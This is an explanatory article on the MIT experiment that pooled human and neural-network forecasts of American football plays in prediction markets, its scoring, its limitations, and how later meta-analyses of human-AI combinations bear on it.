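# Combining human and machine forecasts in prediction markets: the MIT football experiment and its influence

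## Why people and machines might forecast better together

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so a contract's price can be read as a probability. Around 2008 to 2012, Yiftach Nagar and Thomas Malone of the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence used such markets to test whether people and computer programs forecast better together than apart. Groups of people, groups of simple neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) and mixed groups bet on whether the next play in a recorded American football game would be a run or a pass. The mixed groups' forecasts scored best on two of three accuracy measures and matched the programs' forecasts on the third.

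### Formulas, experts and broken legs

The reasons for expecting a gain are much older than the experiment. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical predictions about people, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case in their head, with statistical predictions, in which a fixed formula combines the facts using weights from past cases. The formulas did well, both in his comparison and when researchers repeated it in other fields. Nagar (2013) summed up the evidence in his MIT master's thesis, *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Making Predictions*: models usually predict better than individual experts and almost never predict worse.

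Much of a formula's advantage over an expert is consistency. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while an expert's answer drifts with fatigue, recent cases, and even the order in which the facts arrive. Some researchers have fitted a formula to an expert's past judgments and found that it often predicts better than the expert, presumably because it applies the expert's method more consistently. Having experts confer does not reliably help, since groups can settle on a shared view too early or talk themselves into a more extreme one.

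Meehl also described a case in which a person should forecast better than a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it, but anyone with common sense would drop the prediction. Psychologists still use the term "broken-leg" cases for situations where a person can see why the usual rules no longer hold.

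Experts who override the formula only when there really is a broken leg will improve on it, but those who see broken legs everywhere will bring back the inconsistency that the formula had removed. Nagar conjectured that people were "probably" the better judges of whether an odd pattern marks a real change or just noise. The other human advantage was firmer at the time. In 2012 people took in unstructured information, such as video, far more easily than the software Nagar had available. For example, a viewer could watch a football team line up, while a program had only a few coded numbers to work from.

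### Why combining forecasts helps

None of this yet says that anyone should mix the two kinds of forecast, as opposed to picking the better one. That argument comes from statistics. Take two forecasters who are right on average and whose errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared size of the error). If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

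If two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging their forecasts halves the error variance. With ρ = 0.8 it removes only a tenth, and with ρ = 1 it removes nothing, since both forecasters always make the same mistake. Averaging therefore helps more when the forecasters make different errors. People watching video and programs using coded data may do so because they work from different information.

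The benefit of averaging also depends on the forecasters' relative skill. If their errors are unrelated but one forecaster's error variance is more than three times the other's, the simple average is worse than the better forecaster alone. A mixture can therefore beat the average member and still lose to the best one, so a test of combined forecasting has to compare the mixture with the better of the two forecasters.

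Nagar cites reviews by Scott Armstrong and Robert Clemen in which combining independent forecasts raised accuracy, whether the forecasts came from human judgment or from statistics. Forecasters also often cannot tell in advance which method will be best, and averaging protects them from choosing badly. A few earlier writers had combined people's forecasts with those of models, including Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, whose 1990 article "50% Model + 50% Manager" weighted the two equally. But Nagar found hardly any work on combining forecasts from many people and many models, and he and Malone set out to fill that gap.

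### How a market produces a probability

The MIT researchers pooled the forecasts with a prediction market instead of an average. In American football, the team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards, and on most of them it either runs with the ball or passes it. A PASS contract could pay 1 if the team passes and nothing if it runs, and a RUN contract could do the reverse. A trader who puts the chance of a pass at 0.7 and sees PASS selling at 0.50 expects to make 0.20 on each contract. That trader buys, which raises the price and shows everyone else a higher probability, as Hibbert (2005) explained in *Zocalo* when proposing the open-source market software that MIT later used. The closing price, the last one before trading stops, serves as the group's forecast.

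This differs usefully from averaging because people with no opinion can stay out and people with a strong opinion can stake more. The price is then roughly an average, with weights that depend on each trader's confidence and money. Nagar concedes that nobody knows exactly how closely such a price tracks the traders' mean belief, though researchers commonly treat the price as the best available estimate.

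A market with fewer than twenty people in it has a practical problem, which is that a buyer may find no seller. The economist Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, designed a way around this: a program, called an automated market maker, that always stands ready to trade and moves its price after each trade. Berg and Proebsting (2009), in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, worked out the practical formulas while running markets at Microsoft. For two outcomes the price of PASS is

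p = e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

where q1 is the number of PASS shares the market maker has sold, q2 is the number of RUN shares, and b is a constant that the organizer picks. The two prices always add up to 1.

Suppose b = 100 and the market maker has sold nothing yet, so both prices are 0.50. A trader buys 50 PASS shares. The price rises with every fraction of a share, so the total cost is the change in b × ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b)), which goes from 69.3 to 97.4. The trader pays about 28.1, or 0.56 a share, and the price of PASS ends at 0.62. If the team passes, the shares pay 50 and the trader gains 21.9. If it runs, the trader loses the 28.1. A trader who believes the chance of a pass is exactly 0.62 has no reason to buy more, because the next share costs as much as it is worth to them.

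The market maker here can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3. That is in effect the most the organizer would pay for the forecast.

The constant b is hard to set well. With b = 10 the same purchase would have sent the price to 0.99, and with b = 1,000 it would have stopped at 0.51. Bayesian Investor's *Automated market makers and liquidity* (2013), a blog post by a trader in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, describes the problems caused by too much and too little liquidity. One year the project's market maker offered so much that traders earned easy money by pushing prices from the starting value toward an obvious consensus. The next year it offered less, and prices reached a rough estimate quickly, but traders then had little reason to refine it.

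The MIT markets very probably ran on this formula. Nagar writes that the experiment used a custom version of Zocalo with its automated market maker turned on. In an article on Midas Oracle's *Market Makers for Multi-Outcome Markets*, Chris Hibbert, who developed Zocalo, says that its market maker follows Hanson's logarithmic rule. Zocalo could also match buyers and sellers directly through a list of standing offers. Hibbert's notes for CommerceNet, the non-profit that published his proposal, describe the market maker as an option that the creator of each market could add to that list. The b = 100 in the example above is only an illustration.

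### Three ways to score a forecast

The MIT papers use three measures of how far off the forecast was once the play is over, and lower is better on all of them. The absolute error is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. The Brier score, which the papers call mean squared error, is the square of that distance. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Making Predictions*, a workshop paper by Nagar and Malone with the same title as the thesis, uses base-10 logarithms.

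| Forecast of a pass | What happened | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Pass | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.097 |
| 0.8 | Run | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.699 |
| 0.5 | Either | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.301 |

Absolute error penalizes a forecast of 0.8 four times as much when it is wrong as when it is right, and the Brier score penalizes it sixteen times as much. The log score penalizes extreme forecasts that fail even more heavily, with an infinite penalty for a failed forecast of 1.0.

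The best forecast to report also depends on the score. Suppose the true chance of a pass is 0.8. An honest forecast of 0.8 has an expected absolute error of 0.32, while an exaggerated forecast of 1.0 has one of only 0.20, so absolute error favors overstatement. The Brier and log scores favor the honest forecast. Its expected Brier score is 0.16, against 0.20 for the exaggerated one, and the log score penalizes a forecast of 1.0 infinitely if the play is not a pass. A group that does well on absolute error but less well on the other two may be exaggerating its forecasts and making a few large errors as a result.

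Hanson built the market maker from the log scoring rule, so each trader in effect collects the difference between their own score and the previous trader's. In the example, the trader's profit of 21.9 equals 100 × ln(0.6225/0.5), which is b times the increase in the natural logarithm of the probability on the right outcome.

### The prediction economy

Malone's original plan was much larger than a football experiment. MIT's description of the project, which lists Malone as principal investigator, proposes "prediction economies", networks of people and computers that earn money or points for accurate predictions. Besides prediction markets, such an economy could have markets for relevant information and for services, such as image analysis by people or data mining by machines. Anyone could submit a program to trade on their behalf.

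Prediction markets were attractive because of the incentives they create. People who can turn their expertise into a program have a reason to do so, because the program can then earn them money without further effort. They also have a reason to trade by hand when they know something the programs have missed, and no reason to interfere otherwise. If this worked as intended, it would discourage experts from seeing exceptions everywhere, since each false alarm would cost them money. This assumes that people can tell when they know better than the programs, or that they learn from losing.

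Jason Carver, a master's student of Malone's, built a first version, described in *Architecture of a Prediction Economy* (Carver, 2008). He used Zocalo as the marketplace and added an interface through which programs could trade. He also wrote a server that opened and closed each market automatically and sent the programs coded facts about the coming play, while people watched the game on video. This automation made it feasible to run markets that lasted only a minute or so.

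Carver wrote two kinds of trading agents, which are programs that buy and sell contracts based on their own forecasts. One used a simple rule that started from a 54 percent chance of a pass, then lowered it by a random amount if the team needed only a few yards or raised it by a random amount if the team needed more. The other was a small neural network that took the down, the yards left to a first down, and the yards left to the goal as inputs. Carver trained the network on the first quarter of a 2007 game between the Washington Redskins and the New York Giants, and tested it on a college game between West Virginia and Oklahoma.

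When the network had to predict every play, it got 20 of 32 right, or 62.5 percent. That is weak evidence of skill, because flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in nine. Carver then let the network trade only when its output was close to 0 or 1. With the cutoff at 0.08, it entered 8 markets and predicted 7 correctly, or 87.5 percent. But he had tried eight cutoffs on those same 32 plays and reported the best, so that figure probably overstates the network's accuracy. A fair test would have used a cutoff chosen in advance and plays from a new game.

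More than 11 people and 6 agents traded in the running system, which showed that the software worked. Carver did not compare the accuracy of people, programs and mixtures of the two. He also questioned whether markets would forecast well on this task, but left the question open. Prediction markets are usually thought to work by combining knowledge scattered among many traders, whereas here a quarterback and a coach know the answer, deliberately hide it, and do not trade.

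A year later, in *Simulating prediction markets that include human and automated agents*, another of Malone's students, Chang (2009), made a "smart" agent by tuning the neural network's training and risk tolerance. It traded against three simpler types of agent that represented people. Two of these followed rules, and the third used pooled data from human traders in the laboratory. Some mixtures of smart and simple agents did better than either type alone.

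Chang's simulation makes the hypothesis more credible because it shows that a market can benefit from traders who differ. It is much weaker evidence about people, because whether a mixture wins depends on how its members' errors are correlated, and in a simulation the programmer's choices largely determine that. Realistic prices would not prove that the simulated traders were realistic, either. Othman (2008), in *Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets*, filled a market with agents that do not learn, reason or seek profit, and still reproduced the price patterns that researchers had found in real markets. Chang's agents could not notice a strange formation on the video or lose confidence when the price moved against them. The MIT group had to put real people in the market to find out what they would add.

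## The football experiment and its results

### Twenty plays and 600 markets

Nagar and Malone's group ran 20 laboratory sessions of about three hours each, with 15 to 19 people per session and 351 in total. They recruited from the general public, mainly through web advertisements. They did not require knowledge of football but told people it would help them earn more. Everyone received a base payment plus a bonus of up to 75 percent of the base, proportional to the money in their trading account at the end.

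After some practice rounds, each group watched video of a recorded game. The video stopped just before a play began, and a market in RUN and PASS contracts opened for 3.5 minutes. The researchers had chosen that length based on when people stopped trading in pilot sessions. The video then resumed to show the play. Every session used the same 20 plays, all from the first 30 of one game, excluding any that were not clearly a run or a pass. Nagar does not name the game, which may or may not be the college game on which Carver tested the prototype.

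The agents were ten small neural networks. For each play, they received the down, the yards left to a first down, and whether the previous play had been a run or a pass. The researchers trained all ten on the same plays from one earlier game. The agents ran the same code and differed only in when they entered the market, so they faced different prices. Each agent's trading rule also used the current price, and it traded only on high-confidence forecasts.

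In each session the agents traded in either the first ten markets or the last ten, chosen at random, so each session produced ten human-only markets and ten hybrid ones. People knew that agents would trade in some of the markets but generally could not tell which. The researchers also ran ten sessions with agents alone, bringing the total to 600 closing prices. Each of the three conditions had ten markets per play, so none had an easier set of plays.

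The researchers deliberately gave people and programs different information, to imitate situations in which some useful evidence is difficult or expensive to turn into data.

### The scores

The table gives the results from Nagar's thesis, next to a forecaster who says 50 percent every time.

| Measure | Human-only | Agent-only | Hybrid | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.415 | 0.349 | 0.350 | 0.500 |
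| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.197 | 0.172 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.205 | 0.301 |
| Markets on the right side of 50% | 69.5% | 71.0% | 83.0% | – |
| Passes called correctly | 76.7% | 65.8% | 80.0% | – |
| Runs called correctly | 58.8% | 78.8% | 87.5% | – |
| Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | 0.763 | 0.813 | 0.895 | 0.500 |

The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is the chance that the price of PASS was higher in a randomly chosen market on a pass play than in a randomly chosen market on a run play. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

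Twelve of the 20 plays were passes, so anyone who said "pass" every time would have been right 60 percent of the time. The people and the agents were each right about 70 percent of the time, which looks unimpressive against that baseline. A constant forecast of 0.6 would have had a Brier score of 0.24, which all three groups beat.

The agents scored better than the people on most of these measures, so they are the benchmark for the hybrid markets. The hybrid markets' Brier score was 13 percent lower than the agents', and they gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 percent in 166 of 200 markets, compared with 142 for the agents. The gain looks smaller in the log scores, which imply that the hybrid markets typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 0.62, the agents 0.60, and the people 0.56.

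The hybrid and agent-only markets tied on mean absolute error. That measure rewards exaggerated forecasts, and the agents' forecasts were often extreme, so the tie does little to weaken the case for combining human and machine forecasts. Nagar argues that the Brier and log scores, on which the hybrid markets won, suit football better anyway, because a defense would react the same way to a 90 percent chance of a pass as to a 95 percent chance, while a large error could lose it the play. However, Nagar and Malone's short 2010 workshop paper reported only those two scores.

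The researchers report significant differences in log score (p < 0.05) in the workshop paper. In the thesis, Nagar also marks significant differences in absolute error, though not between hybrid and agent-only markets. The researchers did not test the Brier scores, because squared errors are far from normally distributed and the usual tests assume normality. They also did not test the ROC areas, because there was no accepted method for doing so with repeated forecasts of the same events.

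### Cautious people and overconfident programs

The groups had different faults. Three quarters of the human-only prices lay between 30 and 70 percent, and half lay between 40 and 60. About 70 percent of the agents' prices lay outside the 30-to-70 range. The human-only prices were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that passes happened about as often as the prices implied, but the agents' prices were not.

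Nagar attributes the human traders' caution to risk aversion. That may be right, but a price near 50 percent can also result from confident traders disagreeing with each other. The prices were also well calibrated, which suggests that much of the caution was justified. If events priced at 55 percent happen 55 percent of the time, the market isn't underconfident, but its forecasts are of little use to a coach.

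The Brier score can be split into parts that show this trade-off:

Brier score = variability + calibration error − discrimination

Variability depends only on how often passes happened, so it was 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three groups. Calibration error is low when the stated probabilities match the frequencies, and discrimination is high when the forecasts for passes and runs are far apart. Subtracting each Brier score from 0.24 gives the amount by which discrimination exceeded calibration error, which was 0.043 for the people, 0.068 for the agents and 0.090 for the hybrid markets. Nagar's plot of the parts shows that the hybrid markets discriminated about as well as the agents and were better calibrated. The hybrid markets were slightly less well calibrated than the people but discriminated better.

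However, calibration is hard to measure with only 20 plays. Each play accounts for 10 of a group's 200 forecasts, and the ten near-identical programs probably gave similar prices whenever they forecast the same play. One surprising play could therefore make the agents look badly calibrated over a range of prices.

Nagar also compared how much the errors varied, using the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance. The ratio divides a forecaster's average advantage over a benchmark, in this case always forecasting 50 percent, by the standard deviation of that advantage. On the Brier score, the ratio was 0.41 for the people, 0.39 for the agents and 0.74 for the hybrid markets, which implies standard deviations of about 0.13, 0.20 and 0.14. The hybrid markets' squared errors varied almost as little as the people's and were smaller on average than those of the people or the agents.

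Much of the agents' error came from a few plays. Their average price across ten markets was on the wrong side of 50 percent for five plays, and on four of those the error was between 0.60 and 0.85. People were on the wrong side for three plays, with an average error below 0.58 each time. The hybrid markets were on the wrong side for one play, the game's twelfth, with an average price of 46.5 percent for a pass that happened.

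In informal interviews, people described the cues they had used. Some mentioned the commentators and several mentioned the players' body language, but the clearest example was the formation. Before plays 4 and 29, the offense lined up in the "shotgun", with the quarterback well back from the line to receive the ball and a running back beside him. Fans know that this formation makes a pass more likely, but the agents had no input for it. On play 4, the average probability of a pass was 70 percent in the human-only markets and 31 percent in the agent-only markets. Both plays were passes, and together they account for at least a third of the agent-only markets' total squared error.

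This resembles Meehl's broken-leg case, but the shotgun is a common formation, and a programmer could have coded it as a fourth input. The experiment therefore shows that people supplied information the programs lacked, but it is weaker evidence on whether people are better at spotting when the usual rules no longer work.

### Why the mixture helped: play 29

Play 29 was a pass. The average forecast probability of a pass was 77 percent in the human-only markets and 14.5 percent in the agent-only markets. The unweighted average of the two is 45.75 percent, below the 50 percent needed to predict the play correctly. Each hybrid market had about 17.5 people and 10 agents, and weighting the forecasts by those numbers gives about 54 percent. The hybrid markets also predicted a pass, but this does not prove that they weighted traders by headcount, since a trader's influence on the price also depends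 on money and confidence.

The squared errors show what averaging does when forecasters disagree. The people's squared error was 0.23², or 0.053, and the agents' was 0.855², or 0.731. The mean of those two errors is 0.392. The plain average of the forecasts misses by 0.5425, which squares to only 0.294. The saving of 0.098 is exactly a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts, and this holds for any two forecasts:

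squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (gap between the forecasts)² / 4

This is an illustration using the average prices, and Nagar does not analyze the play this way.

An average forecast always has a smaller squared error than its members have on average, unless they all agree. On play 29, the combined forecast was still far less accurate than the people's forecast alone. Combining can beat both groups overall only if the better forecaster changes from play to play, so that the combination reduces the agents' large errors on plays like 29 and benefits from their bolder forecasts on others. That seems to have happened, since the agents had smaller errors on average but the people were right on all four plays where the agents failed badly.

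Play 12 was one of those four. The people correctly leaned toward a pass, but the agents pulled the hybrid price down to 46.5 percent, which made the hybrid forecast wrong. Anyone using it could at least have seen, from a price so close to 50 percent, that they should not rely on it.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how a plain average would have done over the whole experiment. The people's and agents' Brier scores have a mean of 0.1845. An average of one human-only and one agent-only price would have beaten the agents' 0.172 if the root-mean-square gap between the two prices was more than about 22 percentage points. Plays 4 and 29 alone account for more than half of the disagreement required, and the other plays very probably made up the rest, because the people's prices were usually near the middle and the agents' were usually far from it. Matching the hybrid markets' 0.150 would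 have required a gap of about 37 points, which is possible, but the published figures don't show whether the gap was that large.

This matters because a plain average is much cheaper to run than a market. Nagar writes that the advantage of combining people and agents holds "regardless of the combination mechanism", but the thesis contains no scores for any mechanism other than the market. Elsewhere in the thesis, Nagar more carefully says it is unclear whether markets would beat a simple average, and cites *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which found only small differences between markets, polls and simple models. If the differences are that small, the case for markets rests partly on the incentives that first attracted Malone to them.

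### What 20 plays can support

The experiment's largest limitation is its small number of plays. Each group's 200 forecasts consist of ten forecasts for each of 20 plays, all from a single stretch of one game. A group that is consistently wrong about one play loses five percentage points of accuracy, so the hybrid markets' 12-point lead over the agents amounts to fewer than two and a half plays.

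The evidence looks much thinner when counted by plays instead of markets. The average prices of the hybrid and agent-only markets fell on opposite sides of 50 percent on four plays, and the hybrid markets were right on all four. If both types were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, one or the other would be right all four times about one time in eight. The hybrid markets also disagreed with the human-only markets on four plays, and were right on three. This test is crude because it ignores the size of the errors, but it shows that 20 plays provide little evidence of how the markets would perform in another game.

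The repeated sessions give good reason to believe a narrower claim, that another group from the same public would forecast the same 20 plays better with these programs in the market than without them. Each session had a new group of people, so the experiment sampled people fairly well, even though it sampled few plays.

Even if the hybrid markets did better, the reason is uncertain. They had about 27 traders each, compared with 17 or 18 in a human-only market and 10 in an agent-only one, and a larger crowd might do better whoever is in it. The results suggest that the human-only groups were small enough for size to matter. A single human-only market was on the right side 69.5 percent of the time, but the average of ten such markets was on the right side for 17 of the 20 plays. Different groups must often have disagreed about the same play, and averaging across them removed much of the noise.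 Adding ten people instead of ten agents might therefore have produced some of the same improvement. Comparing markets of equal size, such as hybrid and human-only markets with 27 traders each, would have separated the effect of size from the effect of combining humans and agents.

People and agents in the hybrid markets also influenced each other through prices. People saw prices that the agents had moved and may have learned from them, and the agents' trading rule responded to prices that people had moved. Because their opinions were not independent, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from pooling those opinions and how much came from traders reacting to the price.

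Nagar points out the further complication that people carried their cash from one market to the next, so those who won early, whether through skill or luck, had more influence later than those who lost. This could also have blurred the comparison between conditions, because when the agents traded in the first ten markets, their trades affected how much money people brought to the human-only markets that followed.

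The agents were crude, as Nagar admits, and their trading was naive. They were also too similar, so adding a tenth copy brought almost no new information. Ten copies that all buy the same contract can also push a price further than the evidence justifies, which may explain some of the agent-only markets' overconfidence. Better and more varied agents would have been harder to beat, but they might also have improved the hybrid markets, so it is hard to say which way this limitation biases the result.

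Nagar answers most of these objections by saying that the study was meant as "an existence proof of a situation in which the hypothesis holds true", not to show that combining is generally superior. The experiment can support that claim, but only for the plays, programs and market it used.

The researchers also had uses beyond football in mind. The US Army Research Office and MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped to fund the work, and Nagar gives business competitors and insurgent groups as examples of what such a method might predict. In *Making Business Predictions by Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Prediction Markets*, Nagar and Malone (2011) suggested that the approach may be especially useful where patterns are hard to discern, data are hard to codify, or sudden changes occur. Nagar, Malone and colleagues (2016) made the argument more general in *Essays on collective intelligence*,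 Nagar's doctoral dissertation. They argue that combined forecasts can outperform those of people or computers alone on a class of tasks they call "semi-structured prediction problems".

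## How the result entered the superminds argument

### Computers in the group

The football markets were part of Malone's larger argument about where intelligence comes from. In *Collective Intelligence*, an interview with the website Edge, Malone (2012) argued that intelligence arises in groups as well as in individual brains. Anyone building an intelligent system could therefore let people do some of the thinking, which he said was "not cheating".

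Malone (2018) made the case at book length in *Superminds*. A supermind is a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent, and Malone credits such groups with nearly everything people have achieved. *How Human-Computer ‘Superminds’ Are Redefining the Future of Work*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives examples that range from written language to a turkey sandwich. Malone points out that even Einstein built on a great deal of other people's work.

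Malone sorts superminds by how they make decisions. Hierarchies delegate decisions to particular members, and democracies vote. In a market, the group's decision is the sum of the deals between buyers and sellers. Communities reach an informal consensus through shared norms and reputations, and in ecosystems the strongest get their way. The book has a chapter on making each of these five types smarter.

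The football experiment was useful to the superminds argument because it had measured people, programs and mixtures of the two on the same task. History can show that groups matter, but not that a group gets smarter when computers join it. Malone's experiments on group intelligence can't show this either, because all the members were people. They gave about 200 groups of two to five people a range of tasks and found that some groups did better across all of them. A group's score was only moderately correlated with its members' own intelligence. It was higher when members were good at reading emotions and shared the conversation evenly, which suggests that how a group works together matters.

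*Superminds* (Guszcza and Schwartz, 2019) is an interview with Malone for the consulting firm Deloitte about how people and machines should work together. Malone objected to the phrase "humans in the loop", which usually means that computers do almost everything while some people stand by in case something goes wrong. He preferred to start with a human group and add computers to it, which he called "computers in the group". A computer could join as a tool (a spreadsheet), an assistant (a program that handles simple insurance cases and leaves the hard ones to people), a manager (a traffic light that directs traffic in place of a police officer) or a peer. He called the football markets "one of my favorite examples" of computers as peers.

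The label fits, because no person approved the programs' trades or had the last word on the forecast.

### From "more robust" to "more accurate"

Descriptions of the result became broader over time. In the abstract of their 2010 workshop paper, Nagar and Malone called the hybrid forecasts "more robust" than those of people or agents alone. Malone presented the work at an IBM research colloquium on October 2, 2013, in a talk that the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence lists as "Humans, Machines, and the New Collective Intelligence". Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who attended, wrote on his blog that the hybrid forecasts were the best overall, "both more accurate and more robust to different kinds of errors". He also wrote that the computer forecasts came from different statistical models, but the agents were ten copies of one small network. Malone ended the talk by suggesting that the survival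 of the species might depend on combining human and machine intelligence to choose wisely.

Malone's slides for *Superminds* (2018) reduce the claim to one sentence, "Humans and computers combined are more accurate than either alone." The sentence is the caption to a bar chart of the errors made by humans, computers and the two combined. The same chart and caption appear in his 2019 slides, *Human-Computer Collaboration*.

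The caption accurately describes the results on 20 plays for the two measures in the chart, the Brier and log scores. The chart omits absolute error, on which the hybrid and agent-only markets tied. A footnote correctly limits the claim of statistical significance to the log score.

The caption goes far beyond the evidence as a general statement about humans and computers. Nagar claimed only to have shown that such a case exists. Malone presumably told audiences that the chart was about football, so the caption may not have misled them, but anyone who saw only the slide would take it for a general rule. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence was more careful on its project page, where it limited the finding to "our work so far".

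The 2018 slides also describe a use for prediction markets in corporate planning. In what Malone calls a "cyber-human strategy machine", linked online contests would generate possible strategies and prediction markets would help choose among them. This is much harder than predicting football, because a football market is settled within minutes, while a strategy may take years to succeed or fail. A company also never finds out how its rejected strategies would have turned out, so it can't settle bets on them.

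### The average over 106 experiments

Malone helped to test the general claim in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The team searched three academic databases for experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and included only those that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They narrowed the 5,126 papers from the initial search to 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

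The researchers compared each combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better on average, so a positive effect means human–AI synergy. They measured the effect in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

| Experiments | Effect against the better party alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
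| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human stronger than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the stronger party did better alone than the combination did. The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64, so the AI usually helped the people. But when the AI was stronger, adding a person usually made the result worse.

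The overall effect of −0.23 depends heavily on how often humans or the AI were stronger. The effect was 0.46 when humans were stronger and −0.54 when the AI was, which averages roughly −0.23 if humans were stronger in about three comparisons out of ten. If they had been stronger in a little over half, the average would have been near zero. So the −0.23 partly reflects which tasks researchers chose and how good their AI systems were, and it may not carry over to other tasks.

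About 85 percent of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Only 34 came from creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks alone is not. The press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), was more upbeat, saying that human-AI partnerships "showed much promise in creative tasks".

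The football experiment is too old to be in the sample, but in both splits it would belong to the group that showed losses. Its traders bet on one of two outcomes, and the agents did better than the people on most measures. Yet the hybrid markets' Brier score was better than the agents' by about 0.13 standard deviations, based on the spread of scores across markets. This gain is small, but experiments in which the AI outperformed the people typically showed a loss of 0.54.

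### Advising a person and pooling forecasts

One possible reason for the difference is the way the experiments combined people and machines. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. When there are only two possible answers, the accuracy of that arrangement is

combined accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases where the person corrects a wrong AI − share where the person overrules a right one

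The person improves on the AI only if more than half of their changes are corrections, which is difficult when the AI is usually right. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and others in which people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. Someone who overruled the AI at random on 9 percent of the reviews would also have scored about 69 percent. The participants may have overruled it more often, with some skill, and still done worse than the AI alone.

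The same researchers used an AI with the same accuracy to help people classify pictures of birds. People alone were right 81 percent of the time, and with the AI they were right 90 percent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This would explain why combinations did well when the human was stronger, though they did not test this directly in the meta-analysis.

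In the football markets, the price combined forecasts from people and programs, so nobody had to decide whether to accept the programs' forecasts. A person who distrusted the programs could bet against them but couldn't discard their forecasts.

Pooling can also produce synergy without anyone knowing which party is right. Suppose one forecaster gives two events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, another gives them 0.4 and 0.9, and both events happen. Each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.185. Their average forecast is 0.65 for each event, which scores 0.1225, better than either forecaster. This is possible because averaging forecasts is different from averaging scores, as play 29 showed. Vaccaro and colleagues rightly note that synergy could never occur if a combination's performance were just the average of the two parties' performance.

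The football experiment itself separates advice from pooling less clearly, because people in the hybrid markets saw prices that the programs had moved, which was a kind of advice. Advice can also work well when the person has information that the program lacks. Wladawsky-Berger was reminded of baseball scouts. In Nate Silver's account, their predictions were about 15 percent better than those from statistics alone, because the scouts used the statistics but added what they learned from watching and meeting players.

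The meta-analysis therefore refutes the caption on the slides if it is read as a general rule, but not the football result. It also provides little evidence on Malone's advice to put computers in the group. Most of the experiments studied something close to the human-in-the-loop idea, which Malone had described as "one person, one computer". He recommended groups of many people and programs working as peers, which this literature had mostly not tested.

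### Malone's view since 2024

In an article by MIT Sloan, Malone called the result "our most surprising finding" and said many people would have expected combinations to do quite a bit better. Vaccaro and colleagues did not conclude that combining people and AI is a bad idea, but argued that synergy requires people to be better at some parts of a task, AI to be better at others, and the system to give each part to the right one. Only three of the experiments had assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, was too wide to show whether this approach helped.

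A prediction market might meet the last requirement without anyone assigning the work, if traders know when they have an advantage. People seem to have misjudged their advantage with the hotel reviews, though in a market they might learn from their losses.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the same 74 papers with a focus on learning. Most of the experiments neglected features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Studies that gave such feedback showed somewhat higher synergy. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also got feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results. The football traders got feedback from the video, but they didn't know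 which markets included programs, so they had little chance to learn when the programs were reliable.

Malone's most recent statement is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), in which AI agents find studies, extract the data and update the meta-analysis as new papers appear. This version covers only generative AI and includes 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduces the second difference to 0.20. Few researchers had tested the AI by itself, so that comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes.

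The agents may have made mistakes that affect these figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company check 30 more. That model's decisions matched 83 percent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and it attributed the disagreements to papers it couldn't open. It found no errors in the extracted numbers.

Combinations did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031 for synergy). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for controlled experiments, since they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Malone has nonetheless moved in this direction, from arguing that combinations are more accurate to asking how to divide the work. The football markets offer little guidance on that question, because people and programs forecast the same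 plays. The markets would also not qualify for the new analysis, which excludes simple predictive models.

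## What later forecasting studies found

### Betting on whether studies replicate

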